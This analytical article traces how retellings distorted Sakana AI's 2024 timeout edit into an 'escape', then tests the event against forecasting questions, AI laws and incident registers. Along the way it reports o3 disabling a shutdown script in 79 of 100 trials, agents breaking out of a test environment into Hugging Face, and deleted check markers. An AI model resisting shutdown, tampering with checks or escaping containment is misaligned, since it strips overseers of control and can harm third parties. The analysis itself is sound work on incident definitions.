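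IHRO World's *An AI modifies its own code to avoid being controlled by humans* wrongly said that the system was supposed to "supervise without interfering" in its experiments. The makers had asked it to write and change them. Under the instruction IHRO World described, the edit would plainly have been unauthorized. The article also said, citing the Spanish technology site Genbeta, that the company terminated the AI when it discovered the edit. In fact, the makers released the program's code to the public and went on to build a second version. The article also wrongly called the system the first machine able to modify its own programming. Sandberg had compared the episode in 2024 with EURISKO, a program of the late 1970s that could revise its own rules.

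### The chain of retellings

The table uses the original articles' dates where the record gives them. An undated page could belong earlier or later in the sequence.

| Source | Date | Claim | What it added or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI | 13 August 2024 | The system "tried to modify its own code" | Added "own" (loose) |
| Slashdot, quoting Ars Technica | 14 August 2024 | It began "modifying its own code" | Dropped "tried"; made the limit sound like a deadline for the AI (loose) |
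| Fudzilla | 15 August 2024 | It wrote code that takes longer to run | Reversed the act (false) |
| Basic Thinking | 21 August 2024 | It restarted itself to gain running time | Merged two runs (false); added isolation (contradicted in 2024) |
| Clark | August 2024 | It "attempted to edit the code" | Dropped the self-relaunch; added nothing |
| NISO, quoting Ars Technica | Late August 2024 | It attempted to modify "its own experiment code" | Restored the attempt and identified the file |
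| Metro World News | 1 September 2024 | It "managed to modify" its code | Added security tests (false) and Skynet |
| Astral Codex Ten | September 2024 | It "hacked itself", in the popular version | Reported that version in order to correct it |
| The Daily Galaxy | By April 2025 | It tried to change its startup script | Added "quietly" (false) and loss of control as a prospect |
| Rubila | 19 May 2025 | It tried to "escape human control" | Added the motive (unsupported), a 2023 launch (false) and an untraceable quotation |
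| *This Moment Was Inevitable* | 21 July 2025 | It tried to escape oversight | Changed the quotation; added audits and kill switches (unsupported) |
| Talk Android | Probably 2025 | It modified its "underlying code" | Moved the edit to the AI itself (false) |
| Inspenet | Undated | It reprogrammed itself to evade control | Added the motive (unsupported) |
| El Cronista | Undated | It rebelled and escaped control | Turned an attempt into a completed escape (false) |
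| IHRO World | Undated | It altered its code to avoid control | Added a ban on interfering and the AI's termination (both false) |
| Il Sussidiario | Undated | It extended its running time | Made a recommended sandbox an existing one (contradicted in 2024) |
| van Rijmenam | Undated | It decided to rewrite its own code | Merged three runs (false) |

### Which additions changed the kind of event

Many of the errors don't affect whether the event counts as an AI incident. Whether the system appeared in 2023 or 2024 matters only to a question with a deadline, and a later shutdown by its makers would not change what it had already done. The errors are more useful as a sign of how carefully someone worked, since a writer who gets the year of the announcement wrong probably did not open it.

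Other changes are defensible. "Unexpectedly" has the makers' support, as does "bypass", which Lu and colleagues used, although the word assumes that the limit was binding. "Controlled environment" is loose but hard to call false, because the makers were watching the runs and could stop them.

Changes to which file was edited, where this happened and what the AI was permitted to do are more serious. Saying that the AI edited its underlying code rather than the experiment script turns a routine edit with an awkward result into an AI modifying itself. Placing the event in security tests would make it an evaluation result, and adding an instruction not to interfere would settle the dispute over authorization. Each change affects a detail that a resolver would need, and the original article gives no hint that anyone disputes it.

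The coverage changed the motive most, mostly by describing the time limit in broader and broader terms. The model changed a time limit, which Lu and colleagues described as bypassing "the experimenter's imposed constraints". That is accurate but covers much more than a time limit. Metro World News called the constraints "restrictions imposed by its own creators", IHRO World called them "ethical and safety parameters", and Rubila called them "human oversight controls". Some constraints are safety controls, but it doesn't follow that this time limit was one. A reader who sees only Rubila's phrase can't tell that the model changed a number in a script.

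The phrase "escape human control" overstates what happened. The time limit was a small piece of human control, and the model loosened it, but if that counted as escape, so would any minor breach of a rule. The makers could still read the edit, stop the run and change the program, and they did not report losing any of these abilities. The phrase also implies that the system was seeking freedom, or at least something that control prevents in general. The only thing known to have been at stake was one experiment's running time.

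### Whether large news organizations repeated the escape version

No large international news organization is known to have reported the 2024 edit as an attempt to escape. The Ars Technica report, which seems to have been the source for much of the later coverage, described an AI extending its time, and both quotations of its opening agree on this. According to NISO, Wired also ran a long article on the company, but NISO did not connect the article with any escape.

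The clearest exception among established newspapers is El Cronista, a national business daily. The credits to National Geographic and La Razón are weaker evidence, because a credit shows where a writer claims to have found the story, not that the original used the same words. Metro World News could have taken the loop and the time limit from National Geographic and added the Skynet reference itself. Only the original articles could show whether National Geographic or La Razón reported an escape.

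Searches for the escape wording can also lead to a different event. Rosenblatt (2025) wrote in *AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control*, a Wall Street Journal opinion piece published on 1 June 2025, that an AI model "rewrote its own code to avoid being shut down". The model was OpenAI's o3. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, had given it a script that would switch it off when triggered, and in 79 of 100 trials o3 edited the script so that the shutdown command no longer worked.

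Rosenblatt's headline closely matches the wording used about Sakana AI, but it is better supported. The file controlled whether the model kept operating, and disabling it reduced the testers' ability to stop the model. "Its own code" is imprecise here too, since the testers had written the script. Unlike the 2024 runs, this was a staged evaluation. Rosenblatt's piece appeared 13 days after Rubila's article, so Rubila can't have taken the phrase from it.

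A person who remembers a Sakana AI system that rewrote itself may also be thinking of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which the company announced in 2025 as an "AI that improves itself by rewriting its own code". That description was accurate, because the system was built to edit its agent software.

Large news organizations did report an escape in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face. The record supports the word "escape" in that case. Der Spiegel (2026) wrote that an agent had used a previously unknown trick "to escape a protected test environment", reached the internet and stolen data from another company.

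## Applying forecasting questions and legal definitions to the event

People who write forecasting questions about dangerous AI usually want them to resolve Yes for an event like the Hugging Face break-in, but not for an experiment in which a model misbehaves in a scenario researchers invented. Their criteria therefore tend to include breakouts in one clause and exclude staged scenarios in another.

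A clause against simulations does not exclude the timeout edit, since the file, the chips and the experiment were real, but a clause about escape does not cover it either, since the edit affected nothing outside the project. Whether the edit counts then depends on some other word in the criteria, which the author may have chosen without any case like this in mind.

### Questions that depend on where the AI acted

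Manifold is a website where people bet, mostly with play money, on questions that other users write. The person who writes a question usually also decides how it resolves. Manifold's *Will an AI system be known to have resisted shutdown* had unusually careful criteria. A Yes required an AI system to have "autonomously taken concrete steps to resist being shut down" by the end of 2024, and the resistance had to be real, not simulated.

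The timeout edit meets several of these criteria. Sakana AI announced it in August 2024, within the period. The criteria excluded resistance "in a simulation" and attempts that researchers had deliberately elicited, but the edit was neither simulated nor elicited. One of the author's examples of a Yes was a major AI lab reporting that two systems had resisted shutdown "during normal research and development", which is close to the setting of the 2024 runs.

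The edit does not count as resisting "shutdown", because the time limit stopped an experiment script while the AI system kept running and tried to repair the script. The question's author wanted evidence specifically of resistance to shutdown, such as written notes of an intention that the system then acted on, but the model's reply mentions only a timeout. If Koppel is right that the model was clearing an error the harness had told it to fix, the edit may also fail the requirement that the steps not result from "explicit programming or prompting". The question resolved No on 1 January 2025, which was correct as far as the timeout edit is concerned.

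On Metaculus, also a forecasting site, *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) concerned access to "another computer system" before 2025. The timeout edit would not count, because the model changed a file on the system it was already using. The resolver would not need to decide whether the edit was unauthorized, which is open to argument.

That question opened on 9 December 2024 and closed to forecasts a day later. The 29 forecasters put the chance at 5%, and it resolved No. By then OpenAI had published the o1-preview case, in which a model used the controls of the machine hosting its test. Using those controls is much closer to entering another computer system than the timeout edit is. The 5% forecast suggests that few forecasters expected either event to count.

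A version with a later deadline, 2033, has background text that would favor a different reading. According to the copy in Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, the author was especially interested in actions that an AI's creators might not have predicted "and that are typically seen as morally wrong". The timeout edit surprised the AI Scientist's makers, but few people would call it morally wrong. The background text explains why someone wrote the question and shouldn't override the words "another computer system", though a resolver considering the spirit of the question might give it some weight.

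Metaculus's newer question, *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), uses the phrase "outside its designated environment". A determined reader could argue that an environment includes its time limits, as Dharna and colleagues seemed to assume when they described a sandbox with time limits built in. On that view, a script still running in its third hour has left its designated environment. But the question also requires access to systems outside that environment, and extra running time is not a system. Fourteen forecasters gave a median date of 10 July 2028, two years after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

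Manifold's *When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent?* is the question closest to the popular story in its description of motive. It can resolve if an AI spreads "to gain access to more computing resources" or to keep people from switching it off. Someone who accepted the makers' view of the timeout edit might say that the model was after more computing resources, and someone who confused the edit with the self-relaunch might add that the model copied itself. But the question also requires "new hardware", and the self-relaunch only started copies of the experiment script on the same computer.

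The Manifold question *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* is about "a deployed AI system", which excludes The AI Scientist because it was a prototype run by its own makers. If a university had been using the released version when the same thing happened, the word "deployed" would not have excluded it. The edit still would not have qualified, because an experiment script that a model has been asked to edit is not "clearly restricted".

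### Questions that depend on harm or motive

Some definitions are very broad, and a separate harm threshold excludes small events. In Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, loss of control includes any case where an AI system "operates in ways not intended by its developers". The timeout edit easily meets that description, as does nearly every software bug. The question resolves Yes only if the incident causes more than $100 million in damage during 2026, so the threshold excludes far more events than the definition does. A journalist who quoted the definition without the damage threshold could truthfully report that The AI Scientist had met a published definition of loss of control.

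Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* requires a major AI that "causes or attempts to cause significant harm". Its creator interprets "attempts" broadly, so a chatbot that began advising people not to install security updates would count even without a plan behind the advice. The timeout edit still doesn't meet the "significant harm" requirement, because it could have used at most two more hours of chip time.

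The question's sandbox exclusion covers only models deliberately trained to break out of sandboxes. Nobody had trained The AI Scientist's models to get round time limits, so the exclusion would not apply. "Major AI" means close to the best available, so it could matter that the model is unnamed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o would qualify in August 2024, but a resolver might hesitate over an older model from an earlier stage of the project.

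Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* required a "serious incident" to involve death, serious injury or more than $100,000 of damage, excluding damage to testing equipment. An incident could be attributed to a misaligned agent only if someone demonstrated "unambiguously" that the system "acted maliciously and intentionally" in pursuit of goals that its users and developers had not intended. The timeout edit happened a year too early for this market, but an identical event in 2025 would have met neither standard.

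Users disputed these criteria before anything had resolved. One objected to the demand for direct and unambiguous evidence, writing "No way this is going to resolve yes for anything". They suggested wording the question around what its author would believe, or relying on public registers of AI incidents. The question's author replied that the criteria for misaligned agents were strict "on purpose", to avoid resolving on rumor, and promised to consult the registers. That defense is reasonable, but the user also had a point, because public reports seldom establish what a system intended.

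The same author had written those criteria out of dissatisfaction with another market, Manifold's *The first real AI safety incident will occur*. That market is based on a prediction for 2025 by the investor Rob Toews and resolves however Toews decides, "even if I or others disagree". One trader would have bet it down from 40% to 20% if the outcome had not depended on Toews's assessment.

However, relying on Toews made it easy to forecast whether an edit like the timeout one would count. Toews wrote in the prediction, published in December 2024, that no AI safety incident "has ever occurred in the real world", or at least that nobody had publicly reported one. Sakana AI had reported the timeout edit four months earlier, so Toews had either not heard of it or did not think it counted. In either case, a trader could infer that a similar edit in 2025 would probably not count, even though Toews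 expected the first incident to harm no humans.

Toews (2025) marked the prediction "Wrong" in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*. Toews considered a hacking campaign in which, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude, but rejected it because people had set the goals. For Toews, a true incident would require an AI system "formulating and acting on its own goals" against its users' intentions. The timeout edit doesn't meet this definition even if it was deliberate, because the system's makers set the goal of finishing the experiment. Elsewhere in the article, Toews cited Sakana AI as evidence that another prediction, about AI that builds better AI, was correct.

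None of these questions resolves as Yes for the timeout edit, and none covers a system that loosens a limit on its own work. A hypothetical question, "Will a developer report that an AI system changed a limit the developer had set, without being asked to, outside a staged test?", could easily do both. The developers' 2024 statements would probably resolve it as Yes, but that depends on the word "limit". A similar hypothetical question, "Will an AI system act against its developers' restrictions outside a test?", is much harder to resolve, since a time limit that nobody had described as a rule may or may not be a restriction.

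### Legal definitions

Legislators have also had to define incidents, and a resolver can use some of the terms in their laws. None of the laws' reporting duties applied yet in August 2024, so testing the timeout edit against them is hypothetical. The laws also mostly regulate companies that develop the largest models, known as frontier models, whereas Sakana AI was using other companies' models.

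California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". A summary from the California State Assembly lists four kinds:

- Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.
- Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
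- A frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.

The third kind requires death or injury, so it doesn't cover the timeout edit, which hurt nobody. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, legislators added that requirement by amendment. Without it, the answer might have depended on whether doubling a time limit counts as a loss of control.

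The last kind needs no injury, though the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. It is also the only kind with an exclusion for evaluations, but the exclusion would not apply here because Sakana AI's runs were not designed to elicit deception. The edit does not qualify because the model made it openly, and the definition requires deception. The requirement that the deception be "against the frontier developer" would be a further obstacle, since the time limit belonged to Sakana AI and not to the company that had trained the model.

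The exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit this behavior, meaning deception aimed at the developer's controls. It is narrower than the one implied by the phrase "outside a test" in many forecasting questions. If a model deceived its developer during a test of its hacking skills, the test alone would not be enough for the exclusion to apply.

The law also affects what evidence a resolver will see. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but these reports are exempt from California's public-records law. A question that depends on an official report could therefore resolve No even after a real incident.

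New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, after amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Gluck (2026) compares the two laws in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. According to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the New York law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from causes that include a model evading its developer's or user's control. The timeout edit falls far short of these thresholds.

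The version that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 defined "safety incident" broadly. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* describes four categories, one of which was a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident. The timeout edit arguably fits this category, because the harness had prompted the model to repair an error but nobody had asked for a longer time limit.

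All four categories also required "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which would probably have excluded the edit. Lu and colleagues wrote only of "potential implications for AI safety", and a single doubled timeout is very weak evidence of an increased risk of mass casualties. New York dropped this wording, but a bill before the Minnesota Legislature in 2026 used nearly the same text.

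New York's law has a limited exemption for research. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes it as covering accredited colleges and universities in New York that are doing academic research on AI models. The 2024 project was research, but a company led it, with academic partners at Oxford and in British Columbia.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits companies that sign it to reporting serious incidents involving the most capable models. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Using a few hours of a company's own computing time would not qualify.

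The code separately lists risks that companies must assess, including loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The AI Scientist's developers could still do all three. The definition of a serious incident has no exception for evaluations, but the AI Act does not apply to AI systems made solely for scientific research. It is debatable whether a commercial company's research tool qualifies for that exemption.

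Rep. Moran's office's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a US federal bill, includes near misses, where a serious incident was "reasonably likely to occur" and only luck, or something else unrelated to the developer's safeguards, prevented it. This is relevant to the AI Scientist because it ran with minimal sandboxing, so barriers did little to prevent outside effects in 2024. But the clause also requires a likely danger to national security or public safety, which the time-limit edit never posed. For the same reason, the self-relaunch would not qualify, even though a person stopped it rather than a safeguard.

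### Incident registers

A resolver who tried to avoid these arguments by checking whether a register of AI incidents lists the timeout edit would get a confusing answer. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports and sorts events into incidents and hazards. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines an incident as an event that has led to harm, directly or indirectly, and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to an incident.

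The monitor does have an entry for The AI Scientist. OECD's *Autonomous AI Scientist Raises Scientific Integrity Concerns* (2024), dated 19 August 2024, labels it an "AI Hazard" because the system could flood journals with poor or invented studies and overwhelm peer review. The entry does not mention the time limit, so a resolver who relied on the label alone would count the wrong event.

A language model wrote the explanation, and the OECD warns that entries in the monitor do not represent its official views. Language models also choose the labels, as described in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. They classify the event from a summary, then classify each news article about it, and the event gets the most common label among the articles. If two of three articles are classified as describing a hazard, an event first marked as an incident becomes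 a hazard. The label therefore depends on how journalists told the story, and articles about an AI escaping human control might have produced a different label from the articles about scientific integrity.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm or near harm from AI, does not appear to list the timeout edit, though it may be there under an unexpected title. The absence means little, because volunteers and editors add what people submit, and people are unlikely to submit an edit that the system's makers presented as a blooper.

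Neither register excludes tests. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* covers the UK AI Security Institute's test, although investigators had identified no real-world harm from it. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) describes a malfunction "during testing" that led directly to a cyberattack. Forecasters can therefore expect tests to count in questions that use these registers, unless the criteria exclude them.

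### Putting a number on the wording

The second invented wording is about whether an AI system will act against its developers' restrictions outside a test. If the deadline were the end of 2024, a forecaster estimating the probability that autumn would already know about the timeout edit. The remaining uncertainty would mostly be about how the resolver will read "restrictions", which could mean only stated rules or any limit the developers had set.

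The numbers here are invented. Under the strict reading the forecaster gives 5%, in case some other event qualifies. Under the loose reading the forecaster gives 95%, allowing for a resolver who rejects the evidence. If the chance of a strict reading is 70%, the forecast is:

0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.035 + 0.285 = 0.32

The forecaster gives the strict reading a 70% chance, more than twice that of the loose one, but the forecast is still 32%. If q is the probability that the resolver reads the question strictly, the forecast is 0.95 − 0.9q, so a ten-point change in q moves the forecast by nine points.

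Someone who assumed a strict reading would forecast 5%. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where Yes is 1 and No is 0, so lower is better. If the question resolves Yes, a forecast of 5% scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025, close to the worst possible score of 1, while a forecast of 32% scores 0.4624. If the question resolves No, the 5% forecast does better, with 0.0025 against 0.1024.

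If 32% is the right probability, the expected score for a forecast of 5% is 0.32 × 0.9025 + 0.68 × 0.0025, or about 0.29, and the expected score for a forecast of 32% is about 0.22. The difference, about 0.07, is the square of the error (0.27²).

Most of the remaining expected penalty of 0.22 comes from the question's ambiguous wording. If the resolver announced in advance which reading would apply, the forecaster could say 5% or 95%, and the expected penalty would fall to 0.0475 either way. That is a reduction of more than three quarters, without anyone learning anything new about AI. Asking the resolver in the comments which reading applies may therefore improve the expected score more than another week of reading about the event.

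The best basis for the 70% figure is how the resolver has explained the criteria or decided other cases. The figure should be higher if the author says the criteria are strict on purpose. Examples also help, since they often show which of two meanings the author had in mind.

Even so, two resolvers can agree on the facts and still read one ordinary word differently. The law firm Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* describes a case in which betting markets had offered contracts on who would perform at a televised Super Bowl halftime show, where the rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics. Polymarket decided that her presence was a performance and resolved Yes. Kalshi, where traders had put more than $47 million into the market, read its own terms more conservatively.

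A resolver can also decline to choose a reading. Under the plan for Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, bets would be cancelled for any year that had borderline events and no clear one. That is fair to people who could not have guessed the reading, but it means that forecasts apply only to years that turn out to be clear. Under such a rule, a year whose only candidate was an ambiguous event like the timeout edit would resolve neither yes nor no.

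### Three repairs

Question writers can close the gap by adding a condition that resolvers can check. The condition could specify the layer of code involved, require a breach of a written rule or access control, or require an effect on a third party's system. Each condition can be tested on the timeout edit and the comparison cases. The wordings are invented.

A question can specify which layer must change, counting only edits to a model's weights, its agent software or the harness that runs it. The timeout edit would then resolve No, because the model changed the experiment script. A resolver can usually establish which file a system edited without guessing at its motives. But people sometimes put controls in other kinds of files. If the original timer was in the experiment script, as the screenshot suggests, this condition ignores what made the edit interesting, which is that the model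 changed a limit people had set. It also excludes systems that do harm without touching their own code, including the agents that targeted a real software project in 2026.

A forecasting question could count an action only if it broke a written instruction or got past a password, permission or similar barrier. Resolvers can agree about written rules more easily than about purposes. Under this test, the answer for the timeout edit is No because no such rule is known. That would change only if the makers published an earlier file with a warning beside the timer.

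But this condition rewards developers for writing fewer rules. It can also be too easy to meet. Models have broken written rules in a large share of workplace simulation runs, so if simulations counted, a question with only this condition would resolve Yes almost immediately. Question writers would also need to specify whose rules count. The UK testers had not told their agents to stay off the wider internet, but some of what the agents did broke GitHub's terms of service.

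The question counts an action only if it changed or gained access to a system belonging to someone other than the developer. This is the clearest of the three conditions, because the third party can confirm what happened. Manifold's *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet* similarly requires at least 10 of the infected devices to belong to a different owner from the rest, so an outbreak on 50 devices would not count if one company owned 41 of them.

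A question with this condition would also resolve No for the timeout edit. The condition would leave out any event that stays inside a developer's own company, however alarming, such as an agent quietly disabling its developer's monitoring. If Sakana AI had been renting its machines, the nearly full disk in the checkpoint run would have belonged to someone else, and a literal resolver could call that an effect on a third party. The wording should therefore exclude ordinary use of rented equipment.

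| Case | Changed weights, agent software or harness? | Broke a written rule or access control? | Affected a third party's system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout edit, 2024 | No | None known | No |
| Deleted markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| o1-preview, 2024 | Arguable; it used the controls of the machine hosting the test | Doubtful, since a misconfiguration had left the controls open | No |
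| UK AISI's test, 2026 | No | Yes, if GitHub's terms count | Yes |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Not the main issue | Yes | Yes |

The cases rank differently depending on the condition used. A writer interested in AI that tampers with its own checks should name the layer, while one interested in danger to the public should require a third party. Requiring all three conditions would be a mistake because it would exclude nearly every case in the table.

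### Alexander's objection

The timeout edit meets none of these conditions, but such conditions are easy to write once everybody knows that the edit was harmless. Scott Alexander described this habit in his Astral Codex Ten post on Sakana AI. People in 2010, he wrote, could easily have said that a dangerous AI would lie to users, act in ways its creators had not programmed and did not want, edit its own code to gain power, or hack its way out of a test. By September 2024, he thought, AI had done all of these things, and each had looked boring when it happened.

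Alexander drew a parallel with tests of intelligence. People once thought that a machine able to beat the best human at chess would have to be intelligent, but when Deep Blue did it in 1997 they called it brute-force search. The same thing happened with a test that required matching pronouns to the right nouns, which some scientists had thought a machine couldn't do without real understanding. Alexander suspected that everything looks mechanical once someone explains how it works. For AI safety, he predicted that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". He imagined a future in which everybody knows that AIs sometimes try to copy themselves across the internet and leaves the problem to cybersecurity staff.

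The timeout edit is a good example of the process. An AI removing a restriction on itself had long been a standard warning sign, but within weeks Koppel's remark about clearing an error made this instance seem trivial. No event will ever count if question writers add a new condition after each one like this.

The objection is less damaging to criteria that rest on facts. Koppel's explanation concerns why the model raised the limit, which doesn't affect whether it raised a limit that its developers had set. A resolver applying the first invented wording would reach Yes however dull the mechanism was. Words such as "real" and "truly", which Toews used, are riskier because they let a resolver consider whether the event felt important.

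A trivial instance can also show that the original criterion was too broad. Alexander accepted this, since he didn't want people to live in fear of GPT-4 because it invented journal references. "Edits its own code to remove a limit" covers a coding assistant that raises a timeout. Narrowing it is a correction if the writer does so before the next event and then keeps to the new wording.

Reactions to the Hugging Face break-in went against Alexander's prediction at first. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he described an OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon as seeming spooked. The OECD monitor called the event unprecedented in its summary. But these reactions came in the first days, and Alexander's prediction was about what people think once they are used to such things.

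Another option is a scale with several levels, so that people don't have to decide whether a small event crossed a single threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* proposes warning levels for loss of control, from 0 for normal operation to 5 for a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms. Its warning signs include "unauthorized resource acquisition", so people would still argue over the word "unauthorized", but at a low level, where the answer matters less. Forecasters would still need a cutoff to bet on, such as level 3 by the end of a given year, and someone would have to decide which level an event had reached.
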